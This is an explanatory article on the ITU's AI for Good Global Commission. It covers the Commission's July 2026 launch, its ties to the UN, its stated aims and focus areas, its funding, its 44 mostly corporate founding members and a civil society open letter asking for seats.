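# The AI for Good Global Commission: the UN telecom agency's panel of presidents, ministers and company heads

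## What is the AI for Good Global Commission, and who set it up?

The AI for Good Global Commission is a panel of heads of state, ministers, company executives and heads of international organisations. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, set it up in July 2026 to look for practical ways to make artificial intelligence trustworthy, widely available and useful for development. Its 44 founding members include Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, who co-founded and runs the American business-software company Salesforce. Kagame and Benioff are co-chairs, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the ITU's Secretary-General, is vice-chair. The Commission first met in Geneva on 8 July 2026.

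The ITU also provides the Commission's secretariat, as set out in the undated *Strategic Overview*, a short founding text that gives Bogdan-Martin the title of "Permanent Vice-Chair". The co-chairs, Kagame and Benioff, will serve "an initial term", according to Telecompaper's *ITU formally launches 'AI for Good Global Commission'*, so the presidents and executives in those posts may change while the ITU keeps its seat. Members, called Commissioners, meet once a year at the AI for Good Global Summit, a conference that the ITU already organised. More members are due to join, according to the AI for Good Global Commission's *About Us* page.

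### A telegraph-era agency that moved into AI

The ITU was founded in 1865, eighty years before the UN, at a time when the telegraph was the technology that crossed borders. It later joined the UN system as a specialized agency, which means it has its own member states, budget, governing bodies and elected head. It works with the UN under an agreement, but the UN Secretary-General does not direct it. The ITU has 194 member states, one more than the UN. Unusually for a UN body, it also admits companies. The ITU's *From principles to practice* (2026) puts the wider membership at more than 1,000 companies, universities, civil society groups and international and regional organisations.

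Most of the ITU's work is technical. Radio signals cross borders, and two transmitters on the same frequency can interfere with each other, so governments agree through the ITU which bands of the radio spectrum will serve which uses. The agency coordinates satellite orbits for similar reasons. It also publishes technical standards so that equipment from different makers can work together. In *Together for AI for Good*, her speech to the July summit, Bogdan-Martin (2026) gave telephone numbers and the digital certificates that secure online exchanges as everyday examples. The ITU also tries to extend networks to people who have none, about 2.2 billion by its own estimate.

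Governments steer the ITU's work through two bodies. The Plenipotentiary Conference, which every member state may attend, meets every four years to set the agency's strategy and elect its leaders. Between conferences, a Council of 48 member states acts as the governing body, according to the ITU's snapshot report on the Council's 2026 session. A formal decision by the ITU's members to create something new would normally come from one of these two bodies.

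The ITU gained its place in AI largely by holding a conference, rather than through any of those tasks. It launched the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva in 2017 because, according to Bogdan-Martin, it believed AI could help with problems such as hunger, disease and global warming. The 2023 summit lasted two days and had 40 UN partner agencies, according to the Broadband Commission's *Commissioners at the AI for Good Summit 2023*. The seventh summit, in 2026, lasted four days and had more than 50 partners. By then there was also a year-round programme with almost daily webinars, a start-up competition, training courses, and a community that Bogdan-Martin put at more than 60,000 members.

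Formal mandates came later, starting in 2022, when the Plenipotentiary Conference adopted Resolution 214 on AI and telecommunications. ITU conferences on standards (2024) and on development (2025) also passed AI resolutions. The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), Bogdan-Martin's yearly account to the Council, says that an internal review had mapped over 100 AI activities and that the ITU had more than 470 AI standards and related publications out or in preparation. The ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, also co-chair the working group through which UN bodies coordinate on AI. With this record, the ITU can plausibly invite presidents and chief executives to talk about AI, which it could hardly have done in 2016.

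The Commission also drew many of its members from the summit. The ITU advertised Benioff and Alar Karis, the president of Estonia, on the bill for the 2025 summit. On 23 June 2026, nine days before the Commission's official announcement, the ITU's media advisory for that year's summit listed nine of the 44 future founding members as featured speakers, including all three of the Commission's leaders. The advisory also listed Microsoft as a top-tier sponsor, with Amazon's cloud business and the Chinese equipment maker ZTE in the tier below. All three companies have a senior executive on the Commission. The advisory doesn't mention the Commission, either because the founders were still settling it or because they were keeping it for a separate announcement.

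### Three dates for one launch

News of the Commission came out in stages over eight days, which is why published accounts disagree about when it began.

The American news site Axios was first to report the commission, on 1 July, in *UN launches "AI for Good" commission*. The report drew on an announcement that the organisers had shared exclusively with Axios. It named the co-chairs and some of the members, and gave 8 July as the date of the first meeting. It also counted a policymaker from Saudi Arabia among the members, but the official list has nobody from there. The membership may not have been final, or Axios may have made a mistake.

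Kagame, Benioff and Bogdan-Martin published that list of 44 names the next day, 2 July, when they announced the launch in a statement from Geneva, available as Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission to expand access* (2026). *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), part of a regular survey that Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an emeritus professor of internet policy, writes for the German domain registry DENIC, also uses the 2 July date. On 7 July, The New Times of Kigali reported Kagame's appointment and his plan to attend the first meeting, in an article republished as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

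At the summit on the morning of 8 July, Bogdan-Martin mentioned "the new AI for Good Global Commission" from the main stage, and the Commissioners held their first meeting. Two days later, the technology reporter Chris Stokel-Walker wrote in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026) that the UN had launched the Commission after the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a separate UN meeting that ended on 7 July. That timing fits the public debut, but the Commission had been announced earlier.

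The press exclusive appeared on 1 July, the official announcement came on 2 July, and the Commission first met on 8 July. If one date has to count as the founding, 2 July is the best choice, because the three leaders declared the Commission launched and named its members that day. The Commission's founding texts mention no vote by governments on a resolution, which would have set a firmer date.

Three large events shared the week of 6 to 10 July, which added to the confusion. The first was the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 6 and 7 July, where governments discuss AI policy alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The UN General Assembly created it by resolution 79/325, and the ITU describes it as the first platform on AI governance with an Assembly mandate. The AI for Good Global Summit, from 7 to 10 July, is the ITU's own event, organised with its UN partners and convened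 jointly with Switzerland. It is part conference and part trade fair, and the 2026 edition had more than 200 technology demonstrations, including humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The WSIS Forum, named after the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit of the early 2000s, ran all week. It deals with digital development in general, from internet access to skills, and the ITU organises it with UNESCO, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the UN's trade and development body. In *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026), the ITU counted over 12,000 participants from 177 countries across the week. Nearly all of them came for something other than the Commission, which met inside the AI for Good summit on 8 July, the day after the Global Dialogue closed.

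### What "UN-backed" means

Axios called the Commission "UN-backed" and wrote that the UN and the ITU were convening it together. *No one country or actor can govern artificial intelligence* (2026), from the office of Iceland's president, who is a founding member, describes a commission "convened by the ITU and the UN". The New Times wrote that the United Nations established it "through the ITU". This wording is fair in ordinary speech, since the ITU belongs to the UN system and newspapers also write "the UN" for the World Health Organization. But it can also suggest that the world's governments or the UN Secretary-General approved the Commission, and the public record gives little support for either.

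In 2025 the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states vote, established the Global Dialogue and a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI. It then appointed the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to UN Secretary-General António Guterres's statement on the appointments. The Commission has no comparable history. Its founders cite no Assembly resolution in the launch announcement, in the *Strategic Overview* or on the Commission's website. The announcement describes the Global Dialogue, but not the Commission, as "UN-mandated".

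In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms*, Guterres publicly welcomed the Assembly's decision to set up the two other bodies. The Commission's launch announcement quotes Kagame, Benioff and Bogdan-Martin but not him, and he is not a member. He may well have known of the plan and approved of it, but nothing in the founding texts gives him a part in it. Readers can easily get this wrong because he and Bogdan-Martin, who runs the ITU, both have the title Secretary-General. Even careful reporters mix them up, as Stokel-Walker does at one point by calling Bogdan-Martin the UN Secretary-General.

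The ITU's Council, which represents its member states, met from 28 April to 8 May 2026, less than two months before the launch. Its papers included Bogdan-Martin's report on all the ITU's AI work, including school robotics clubs and a chatbot for infrastructure planners. The report discusses the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel at some length but never mentions the Commission. The Council "noted" the report, which means that delegates received it without taking a decision on its contents. The ITU's published summary of the session doesn't mention the Commission either. Officials may have briefed governments in private. The Council's chair that year, Nigeria's communications minister Bosun Tijani, became a founding member of the Commission weeks later, so he presumably heard about it early.

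It is reasonable to argue that the commission needed no vote by member states. They had already told the ITU to work on AI, through Resolution 214 and its successors, and had watched it build up the summit for nearly a decade. They elect the Secretary-General to run the agency, and convening a panel of prominent people to advise and advocate is a normal part of that job. In November 2026 they elected Bogdan-Martin to a second term, according to the ITU, though that was a vote on her leadership as a whole. But a general mandate to work on AI doesn't settle who should sit on such a panel or what it should recommend. As far as the published papers show, the ITU's 194 members have taken no position on those questions. Eight of them have a president or minister among the commission's founding members.

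Going through the agency also meant the founders didn't need the General Assembly's consent, which could have been hard to get and might still be under negotiation. The US government rejects the UN's dialogue on AI governance, as DENIC noted in the same survey. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, told the Geneva summit that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible".

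The Commission is "UN-backed" in the sense that one UN agency created it, staffs it, hosts its meetings and holds a permanent place in its leadership. It also has some support from elsewhere in the UN system, as the heads of UNDP, UNESCO and the World Intellectual Property Organization are founding members. But the UN's member states did not vote for it, and the UN Secretary-General did not set it up. Campaigners who objected to its make-up seem to have understood at once that the ITU was responsible for it. ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026) records that the day after the first meeting, over 45 civil society organisations, academics and experts published an open letter asking the ITU for seats.

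## What is the Commission meant to do?

The founders describe the Commission's job in two short texts, the *Strategic Overview* (fewer than 500 words) and the "About Us" page on the Commission's website.

The *Strategic Overview* says the Commission's purpose is "not simply to advance dialogue" but to "help identify practical pathways" towards greater trust, responsible innovation and stronger human capability. A "pathway" could be a law, a technical standard, a fund or a school course. Helping to identify one is a modest promise, because somebody else would still have to pay for the work and carry it out. The launch announcement, as reported by the South African news site IT-Online, was bolder and said the Commission would also expand access and help AI solve real-world problems "at the speed the technology demands".

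### Convene, examine, advocate

The founders name three working methods on the "About Us" page. One of them, "Convene", means bringing leaders from government, business and international institutions together once a year. An earlier version of the page also included civil society. These meetings may lead to private deals, for example between a minister who needs computing power and an executive who sells it, but the founders don't promise a joint declaration.

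"Examine" means studying how people, data, software and AI agents work together across the "AI value chain". AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and the value chain is everything from chips and data centres to the finished app. The stated purpose is to "inform responses" to opportunities and risks. The founders don't name a product for this method either, though visitors to the Commission's home page can sign up for news of "reports". Such reports would draw on international statistics, scientific research and the experience of earlier technologies. The founders give one example of that experience in the Overview, the policies governments tried on social media platforms. They mention no research staff beyond the ITU secretariat.

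"Advocate" has the clearest product, the "call to action", which the founders define as a concise statement of shared priorities with concrete initiatives. For example, a call on disaster warnings might open with the goal that every country should be able to send alerts to mobile phones, then list the governments and phone companies that will make this possible in ten countries by a certain date.

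The day after the first meeting, the Office of the President of Iceland wrote that the Commission's task includes making "policy recommendations", a phrase the founders don't use in either text. A policy recommendation is a proposal for what governments should do, such as requiring companies to report serious AI accidents, and anyone can check later whether they did it. A call to action can be addressed to anybody, and can be for money or projects instead of laws. Neither would be binding, but an executive can more easily sign a pledge to train teachers than a recommendation to regulate their own products.

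The two descriptions are compatible, since a call to action could include advice to lawmakers, and the founders plan to look at "policy choices". The Icelandic office may just have been summarising loosely. But if President Halla Tómasdóttir expects the Commission to recommend policies, she can press for that as a member.

### Trust, access and impact

The Commission has three focus areas, which its founders call AI Trust, AI Access and AI Impact. The founders seem to have chosen these areas before the members met. A week before the first meeting, Benioff told Axios that the Commission would deal with AI infrastructure, "trust and safety", and AI's impact on health, education, food security and disaster response. The founders say the Commission will revisit its priorities as AI develops.

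The "About Us" page presents the three areas as a way to unlock AI's benefits and address the barriers to its "full and fair deployment". This assumes that the world needs more AI and that it should be shared more fairly. On this view, distrust is a barrier, along with poor infrastructure and a shortage of skills.

**AI Trust** aims to promote public trust through responsible AI. The Commission will examine "the appropriate level and sources of intervention" that responsible development needs, while leaving room for innovation and "economic resilience". The technology companies on the Commission could, for example, agree to attach the same machine-readable label to all the images and video their AI systems generate. The ITU and other standards bodies already work together on detecting deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI, and have published two papers on the subject.

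The wording doesn't settle the main arguments about regulation. "Level" could refer to how strict the rules are, or to whether they are national or international. "Sources" could be parliaments, regulators, standards bodies, courts or the companies themselves. People who want governments to license powerful AI systems could accept this sentence, as could people who want only voluntary codes. Axios noted that governments are "miles apart" on regulation and expected the group to struggle to agree on concrete goals, so vague wording may have been necessary to bring these members together. The founders also don't define "responsible", which matters because a good advertising campaign can raise public trust without making products safer.

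**AI Access** is meant to close the gap in infrastructure and skills so that countries, especially developing ones, can deploy AI "rapidly and responsibly". The ITU could build on its AI for Good Sandbox, a shared platform which it says offers researchers computing power, open datasets and AI models. Amazon and Microsoft, which both run large cloud-computing businesses, could give the Sandbox a fixed amount of computing time each year, reserved for universities in developing countries.

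Whether that would close the gap depends on what "access" means. A country can rent computing power from a foreign company, or it can own data centres and train its own engineers. Renting is quicker and cheaper at first, but the supplier can raise the price or cut off the service. The founders mention both infrastructure and skills without choosing between these models. They also don't address who would pay, or explain what should happen when "rapidly" and "responsibly" conflict, for example when a health ministry could have a diagnostic tool this year but needs another year to test it on local patients.

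Under **AI Impact**, the Commission would identify the global challenges "best addressed by AI" and forge commitments between governments and companies to expand AI solutions quickly. Early warning of storms and floods is a good candidate. In *State of the Union Address*, her April speech to the ITU Council, Bogdan-Martin (2026) counted only 45 countries that could send such warnings to mobile phones. The ITU has used an AI tool to map where people in 33 countries live outside network coverage and would miss an alert. Governments and network operators could commit to covering the worst of these gaps.

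That example also shows how hard it is to decide which problems AI addresses best. AI can find the people without coverage, but reaching them takes radio masts, electricity and agreements with phone companies. The founders give no test for choosing one challenge over another, such as the number of lives saved per dollar or a comparison with cheaper methods that don't use AI. They also don't say what counts as a "commitment" or who would check that a company or government had kept it.

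The founders promise more action on access and impact than on trust, the area that includes any limits on what AI companies may do. They write of "closing" a gap in access and "forging" commitments on impact, but they describe only "examining" in the area of trust.

### Questions on the list, and questions left off

In the *Strategic Overview*, the founders give a fuller account of what the Commission will study:

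- how people, data, applications and AI agents work together
- what large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can and can't do
- how to improve access to infrastructure and to reliable data in many languages
- whether workers are ready for AI
- how to balance fast innovation with transparency and accountability
- how societies should respond to unintended consequences or harm
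- how the concentration of computing power and data affects AI's development
- how reliance on generative AI could affect people's judgment, learning and resilience, especially among the young

This is a serious list, and some of it is awkward for the members. The Commissioners include senior executives of Amazon and Microsoft, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most advanced AI runs on. A frank study of concentrated computing power would be partly about their businesses. The founders ask only how concentration affects AI's development, not whether anyone should reduce it.

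The question about language data is more practical. A language model learns from text, so it tends to work worse in languages with little text online. A health chatbot that gives good advice in English may give poor advice in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. Governments, broadcasters and universities often hold archives that could help, so a commission that includes presidents and software companies might be able to improve this.

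The "About Us" page leaves out much of the list. On it, the founders repeat the question about people, data and agents and refer in general terms to risks, accountability and skills, but they don't mention concentration, language models, data in many languages or the effects on young people. Both texts are introductions, and the shorter list may be just a summary. However, most people will read the website version, and the founders haven't said which version sets the agenda.

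Neither text mentions military use or loss of control, the danger that advanced AI systems could act against people's wishes in ways people can't correct or stop. Neither uses the words "safety", "security", "privacy", "human rights" or "energy", although Benioff mentioned safety to Axios.

The broader phrases could cover some of this. "Unintended consequences or negative outcomes" could include almost any accident, and the founders open the Overview by noting that AI lets software "reason, decide and act autonomously". Some subjects can also reasonably be left out, since the ITU is a civilian agency and a panel that took on weapons might never get to schools and clinics. The founders say the Commission will complement the UN's scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue, so they may be leaving the gravest risks to those bodies, though they don't say so.

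Even so, loss of control is a strange omission for a body with "trust" as its first focus area. The Scientific Panel presented its first report at the Global Dialogue that same week. According to IISD, a research institute that covers UN meetings, the panel warned that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growth. That warning was available to the Commission's members, and it bears directly on whether the public should trust AI.

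### Rules, staff and money

The Commission's only public working rules are that it meets yearly at the summit, the ITU provides its secretariat, its co-chairs serve an "initial term", and it has a permanent vice-chair. Telecompaper doesn't give the length of the initial term. Bogdan-Martin will probably remain vice-chair for another four years, since the ITU's members have re-elected her.

These few rules give the ITU considerable influence. Presidents and chief executives who meet once a year can't write reports or negotiate the details of a project, so the secretariat will probably write the first draft of most things and run the work between summits. Meeting annually also makes it hard to keep the promise to move at the speed of the technology, unless members or their deputies do a lot between meetings. The founders mention no working groups or deputies.

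The founders don't explain who chooses new Commissioners, by what criteria, or how long they serve. They also give no voting rule. A call to action is supposed to state "shared priorities", which suggests that members must broadly agree. With 44 members, that would favour statements general enough for everyone to accept. It is unclear whether members can disagree in public, or whether signing a call commits their governments or companies to anything.

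Neither text contains a target, a deadline or a duty to report on progress, and the Commission has so far given no figure that outsiders could measure it against. The ITU does set numerical goals elsewhere. Its Partner2Connect programme collects pledges to extend internet access, and in July 2026 the ITU announced that they had passed the $100 billion target. Pledges aren't the same as money spent, but outsiders can at least compare the total with the target. Bogdan-Martin has also cited a goal of connecting 20 million refugees and other displaced people by 2030.

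The ITU Council oversees the agency's budget, so its papers are a natural place to look for the missing rules. The Commission isn't mentioned in any of the 32 titles in the ITU's *Information Documents* (2026), which lists background papers for the year's session, or in the 50 titles numbered 91 to 141 in its *Contributions* (2026), which lists formal papers. Both lists include papers from as late as November, four months after the launch. The Council also held an extraordinary session on 25 August, but *ITU Council Holds Extraordinary Session* (2026), from the regional communications body RCC, describes an agenda about whether Qatar could still host the November conference. Governments may have discussed the Commission in meetings whose records aren't public. For instance, only registered users can open the ITU's *Provisional Summary record of the ninth Plenary meeting* (2026).

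The budget papers do show how the ITU pays for AI for Good as a whole. In the ITU's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026), Bogdan-Martin asked for 1 million Swiss francs for "AI initiatives", partly to sustain the agency's "convening role". Delegates approved the sum at that ninth meeting. Their resolution, the ITU Council's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026), assigns the money specifically to 18 consultants and short-term project staff in 2026 and 2027. That is at most about 55,600 francs each on average, which pays for little working time in Geneva. Delegates evidently wanted a clearer picture of who was paying for AI for Good, because they also told Bogdan-Martin to report to the November conference on its finances, including donations in cash and in kind, and to recommend how to sustain the platform.

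The resolution doesn't name the Commission, which the founders hadn't yet announced. Some of the 18 may work for the Commission's secretariat, or the ITU may use permanent staff. A few meetings and short statements need not cost much, and the Commissioners' governments and companies may pay for their travel. Larger research reports or projects would need other funding, and companies are an obvious source.

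Companies already fund related ITU work. The ITU's *Report on voluntary contributions and sponsorships received in 2025* (2026) lists 180,000 francs from Microsoft and 75,000 from Amazon's cloud business for that year's AI for Good summit. Google gave about 786,000 for AI and robotics training. Salesforce, Benioff's company, isn't on the list, which covers only cash. The Chinese equipment maker Huawei and the American satellite company Viasat together gave about 52,000 francs for the Broadband Commission, the older ITU body that the founders say they are building on. If the ITU uses the same format next year, its list for 2026 should show whether anyone gave cash specifically for the new Commission.

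## Who are the 44 founding members, and who is missing?

Leaders of companies and investment firms hold 27 of the Commission's 44 founding seats, or about 61%. Presidents and ministers hold eight. The other nine members are five heads of international organisations, an African Union official, the head of a trade association and two people from non-profit bodies.

These figures come from the numbered list in the launch announcement that Salesforce published. Insurgente, a Spanish activist news site, reached the same figure of 27 for companies and funds in *La Comisión para la IA de la ONU nace con amplia mayoría* (2026).

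| Kind of member | Seats | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of state | 3 | Paul Kagame (Rwanda, co-chair), Alar Karis (Estonia), Halla Tómasdóttir (Iceland) |
| Government ministers | 5 | Zhaslan Madiyev (Kazakhstan), Emma Theofelus (Namibia), Bosun Tijani (Nigeria), Josephine Teo (Singapore), Cina Lawson (Togo) |
| African Union | 1 | Lerato Dorothy Mataboge, commissioner for infrastructure and energy |
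| Heads of international organisations | 5 | Doreen Bogdan-Martin (ITU, vice-chair), Alexander De Croo (UNDP), Khaled El-Enany (UNESCO), Daren Tang (World Intellectual Property Organization), Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala (World Trade Organization) |
| Companies that build AI models or chips | 8 | Jack Clark (Anthropic), James Manyika (Google), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Andy Jassy (Amazon), Aidan Gomez (Cohere), Ren Ito (Sakana AI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Cristiano Amon (Qualcomm) |
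| Telecom operators | 5 | Sunil Bharti Mittal (Bharti Enterprises), Ralph Mupita (MTN), Christel Heydemann (Orange), Mukesh Ambani (Reliance Industries), Margherita Della Valle (Vodafone) |
| Telecom equipment maker | 1 | Xu Ziyang (ZTE) |
| Companies that mainly use AI or sell services built on it | 11 | Marc Benioff (Salesforce, co-chair), Julie Sweet (Accenture), Denis Machuel (Adecco), Lakshmi Mittal (ArcelorMittal), Cécile Béliot (Bel Group), Vishal Talwar (FedEx), will.i.am (FYI.AI), Anthony Tan (Grab), David Schwimmer (LSEG), Albert Bourla (Pfizer), André Hoffmann (Roche) |
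| Investment firms | 2 | Lu Zhang (Fusion Fund), Chamath Palihapitiya (Social Capital) |
| Industry association | 1 | Vivek Badrinath (GSMA) |
| Foundations and other non-profits | 2 | Jesper Brodin (The B Team and IKEA Foundation), Father Eric Salobir (Human Technology Foundation) |

### Members who are hard to classify

The founders advertised "Heads of UN agencies", which fits four of the five people in the international row. The ITU, UNESCO and the World Intellectual Property Organization are specialized agencies, and UNDP is part of the UN itself. The World Trade Organization (WTO), headed by Okonjo-Iweala, isn't a UN agency. It cooperates with the UN but has its own treaty and members. Okonjo-Iweala has good reasons to take an interest in AI, since chips, software and data cross borders, but her seat doesn't add to the Commission's UN backing.

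Mataboge could go in either of two rows because she is neither a national minister nor the head of an international organisation. She is a senior official of the African Union, which has 55 member states. She already had the title "commissioner" before she joined this Commission, because the African Union gives it to the people who run its departments.

Of the three presidents, only Kagame runs his country's government. Karis and Tómasdóttir are heads of state in parliamentary systems, where the prime minister and cabinet decide on budgets and propose laws. They can bring attention and contacts, but their governments would have to agree to any money or new rule they promised. No prime minister is on the list, although Madiyev is Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister as well as its minister for AI.

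Salobir comes closest to representing civil society. He worked in investment banking before he joined the Dominican order in 2000, according to the AI for Good Global Commission's *Commissioner — Father Eric Salobir*. He advises the Holy See, and in 2012 he founded a network of experts on technology, ethics and spirituality. In 2016 he founded the Human Technology Foundation, which the biography describes as independent. It helps public and private decision-makers think about the ethics of digital technology, "with a view to greater respect for human rights". The foundation's work is in the public interest, but it is different from campaigning for people whom AI has harmed.

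Brodin fits the usual meaning of the term less closely. He chairs The B Team, a non-profit group of business leaders who argue for more responsible companies, and advises the charitable IKEA Foundation. He previously ran Ingka Group, the largest IKEA retailer.

The musician will.i.am is on the list as the founder and chief executive of FYI.AI, a technology company. The commission's biography of him, *Commissioner — will.i.am*, also lists him as a goodwill ambassador for the ITU's AI skills programme and a professor of practice at Arizona State University. Universities generally give that title to people with professional experience, so it doesn't make him an academic researcher.

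Business keeps its majority under any of these choices. It would lose it only if at least five of the 27 company members moved to other rows. Badrinath could easily be counted with the companies, because the GSMA is the trade association of mobile phone operators. That would give business 28 of the 44 members, or nearly two-thirds.

### Companies that build AI, carry it and buy it

The 27 companies have different interests in AI, and only eight build its models or chips. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Canada's Cohere and Japan's Sakana AI develop models. Nvidia designs chips mainly for data centres, and Qualcomm designs them mainly for phones and other devices. These eight companies also have ties to one another. Amazon and Google, for instance, have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which competes with both.

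Of the six model developers, only Amazon and Cohere have their chief executives on the Commission. Microsoft's Smith is its vice chair and president, Google's Manyika oversees research and work on technology and society, and Anthropic's Clark is a co-founder and its Head of Public Benefit. People in such posts probably know more about public policy than their chief executives and may have more time for it, but they might need approval from above before promising, say, to delay a product or give away computing power. Across all 27 companies, 17 members have the title of chief executive.

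The telecom industry has seven seats, almost as many as the AI builders. Bharti, MTN, Orange, Reliance and Vodafone run phone networks or own companies that do, ZTE makes network equipment, and the GSMA is the mobile operators' trade group. Their presence is natural on a body created by the ITU, and it suits the goal of wider access, since people can't use an online AI service without a connection. The companies would also gain from public money for networks.

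The largest group is companies that mainly buy AI or build services with it. It includes a staffing agency (Adecco), a steelmaker (ArcelorMittal), a cheese producer (Bel), a delivery company (FedEx), a ride-hailing service (Grab), the owner of the London Stock Exchange (LSEG) and two drug makers (Pfizer and Roche). Customers like these can give the panel useful evidence. A drug company knows whether AI has shortened its research, and a staffing agency sees early which jobs employers have stopped filling.

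Salesforce is a borderline case. It sells AI agents to businesses and describes its work as integrating "humans, agents, apps, and data" on one platform, so Benioff's company is both a customer of the model developers and a seller of AI products. FYI.AI is also borderline. Counting both as AI builders would raise the total from eight to ten.

### Absent companies and governments

Early press reports gave a misleading picture of who had joined. Axios named a Saudi policymaker who isn't on the published list and left out Togo's minister and Google's Manyika, who is number 20 in the official announcement. *Salesforce CEO Co-Chairs Global AI Commission* (Carey, 2026), an article for the trade site UC Today, didn't mention Manyika either. Neither report promised a full list, but readers could easily have concluded that Google hadn't joined.

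OpenAI and Meta are absent. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and develops its own AI models. The founders haven't said whether they invited either company. The two companies' absence limits what the Commission could achieve through voluntary promises. If its members agreed to label AI-generated images, for example, the promise wouldn't cover images made with ChatGPT or Meta's tools unless OpenAI and Meta also agreed to it. ZTE is the only Chinese company with a seat, so DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known model developers, are missing too.

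The governments of the largest powers in AI policy are missing too. Carey pointed out that the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom have no government representative and are present, "if at all, only through their private sector". India's government is also absent. Twelve of the 27 companies are American, while India has Reliance and Bharti, Britain has LSEG and Vodafone, and China has ZTE. Estonia, an EU member state, has a seat, but the European Commission and other EU institutions do not.

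Company heads can't speak for their governments, even when they have close ties to them. Nvidia's Huang joined a US presidential council in 2026, according to the AI for Good Global Commission's *Commissioner — Jensen Huang*. He may be able to pass messages to the US government, but he can't commit it to anything.

The founders promised to connect leaders who "build technology, deploy it at scale, shape policy and represent communities". Yet none of the eight AI builders on the Commission has its headquarters in any of the eight countries with a president or minister on it. Six of the builders are American, one is Canadian and one is Japanese. Singapore, the home of Grab, is the only country with both a government member and a company member. The governments on the Commission can regulate AI products sold in their own countries, and Estonia applies EU law. But they have little say over how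 Anthropic or Google trains a model or who may buy Nvidia's chips.

### Absent groups and agencies

No trade union has a seat on the Commission, although one of the questions its founders set is whether workers are ready for AI. The members who know most about that subject are employers, consultants and a recruiter. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency in which unions and employers vote alongside governments, is also absent.

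Health, one of Benioff's priorities for the Commission, has a similar gap. Pfizer and Roche can speak about medicines and tests, but the World Health Organization has no seat, and neither do any hospitals or patient groups. The UN human rights office is also missing. The secretariat can ask any of these bodies for advice, but they won't have a member's say in the Commission's priorities.

Nobody on the list works mainly as a university researcher. The Commission has scientific knowledge, since Cohere's Gomez co-invented the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. But it lacks experts who don't work for a company that sells or buys AI. The UN's Scientific Panel has several. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who also teaches at Columbia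 University. The panel also includes company staff, such as Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, so the UN evidently thinks the two groups can work together.

The founders may believe that academics already have a suitable place on the panel that the Commission is supposed to complement. That would explain having only a few academics on the Commission better than having none. The panel can assess evidence, but it can't stop Commissioners from misreading that evidence when they write a call to action.

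### The open letter to the ITU

Within a week of the launch announcement, civil society groups wrote to the ITU about the missing seats. *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and other signatories, lists 37 organisations and 11 individuals, though "Amaranta" and "ONG Amaranta Chile" may be the same organisation.

The signatories do a wide range of work, but none is a trade union. The Association for Progressive Communications, Derechos Digitales and Paradigm Initiative campaign on digital rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute and research centres at the National Law University Delhi and the University of Pennsylvania study technology policy. The Committee to Protect Journalists and Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism are journalism organisations, and the 5Rights Foundation works on children's lives online.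 The Global Network Initiative, which also signed, has technology companies among its own members. Individual signatories include David Kaye, a former UN expert on freedom of expression, and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's use of the internet.

More than half of the organisations work mainly in Africa, Asia or Latin America, so they could help the founders keep their promise to ensure "the participation of developing countries". Several are from Latin America, which has no government or company on the Commission.

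The letter's signatories welcome the Commission, praise the ITU's work on AI and offer to help. They don't ask any company to leave. They complain about the "apparent absence" of meaningful civil society and academic representation, both among the members and in how the Commission is run. The letter later refers to a "limited presence", which is more accurate if Salobir counts as representing either group.

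The signatories argue mainly from the history of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which began in Geneva in 2003 and dealt with how to govern the internet and spread its benefits. They say governments accepted there that they and business couldn't settle these matters alone. Governments adopted the multistakeholder model, in which civil society, academics and technical experts also take part, each with their own knowledge and claim to be heard. The ITU has looked after that legacy for more than twenty years, so the signatories find the Commission's membership "difficult to reconcile" with principles that the ITU itself has promoted.

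They argue that seats alone aren't enough, and that the different groups must also be able to debate openly and challenge each other's assumptions. They base this on principles from NETmundial, a 2014 conference on internet governance in Brazil. They complain that other AI bodies often invite civil society to observe, or to comment once the priorities are settled. The complaint partly applies to the Commission, because its founders had published its three focus areas before its first meeting.

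Recent UN texts support the signatories on the general principle. An earlier campaigners' letter about the Global Dialogue, Derechos Digitales' *Letter to UN AI Global Dialogue Co Chairs* (2026), quotes the General Assembly's twenty-year review of WSIS. In that review, governments reaffirmed "the value and principles of multi-stakeholder cooperation and engagement" and named civil society and the academic community among those who should take part. In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement that covers AI governance, they had also called for "meaningful participation of all stakeholders".

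The ITU could reply that these texts are about governing technology, whereas the Commission makes no rules and needn't give a seat to everyone with an interest. Civil society also had other ways to take part that week. The ITU had invited civil society leaders to the WSIS Forum's high-level sessions, along with ministers and chief executives. The signatories also praise the Global Dialogue's organisers for including them.

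This reply is less convincing because the Commission's website describes the Commission as a "multistakeholder group", the standard the letter applies, rather than as a meeting of governments and industry. Access to a different meeting also doesn't help a rights group that wants to question a draft call to action.

The signatories want "meaningful, independent civil society and academic participation within the Commission itself", which most naturally means seats, and "structured mechanisms" through which civil society can inform its work on a continuing basis. They don't say how many seats they want or who should fill them. They also ask the ITU to clarify how the Commission relates to other UN bodies on AI.

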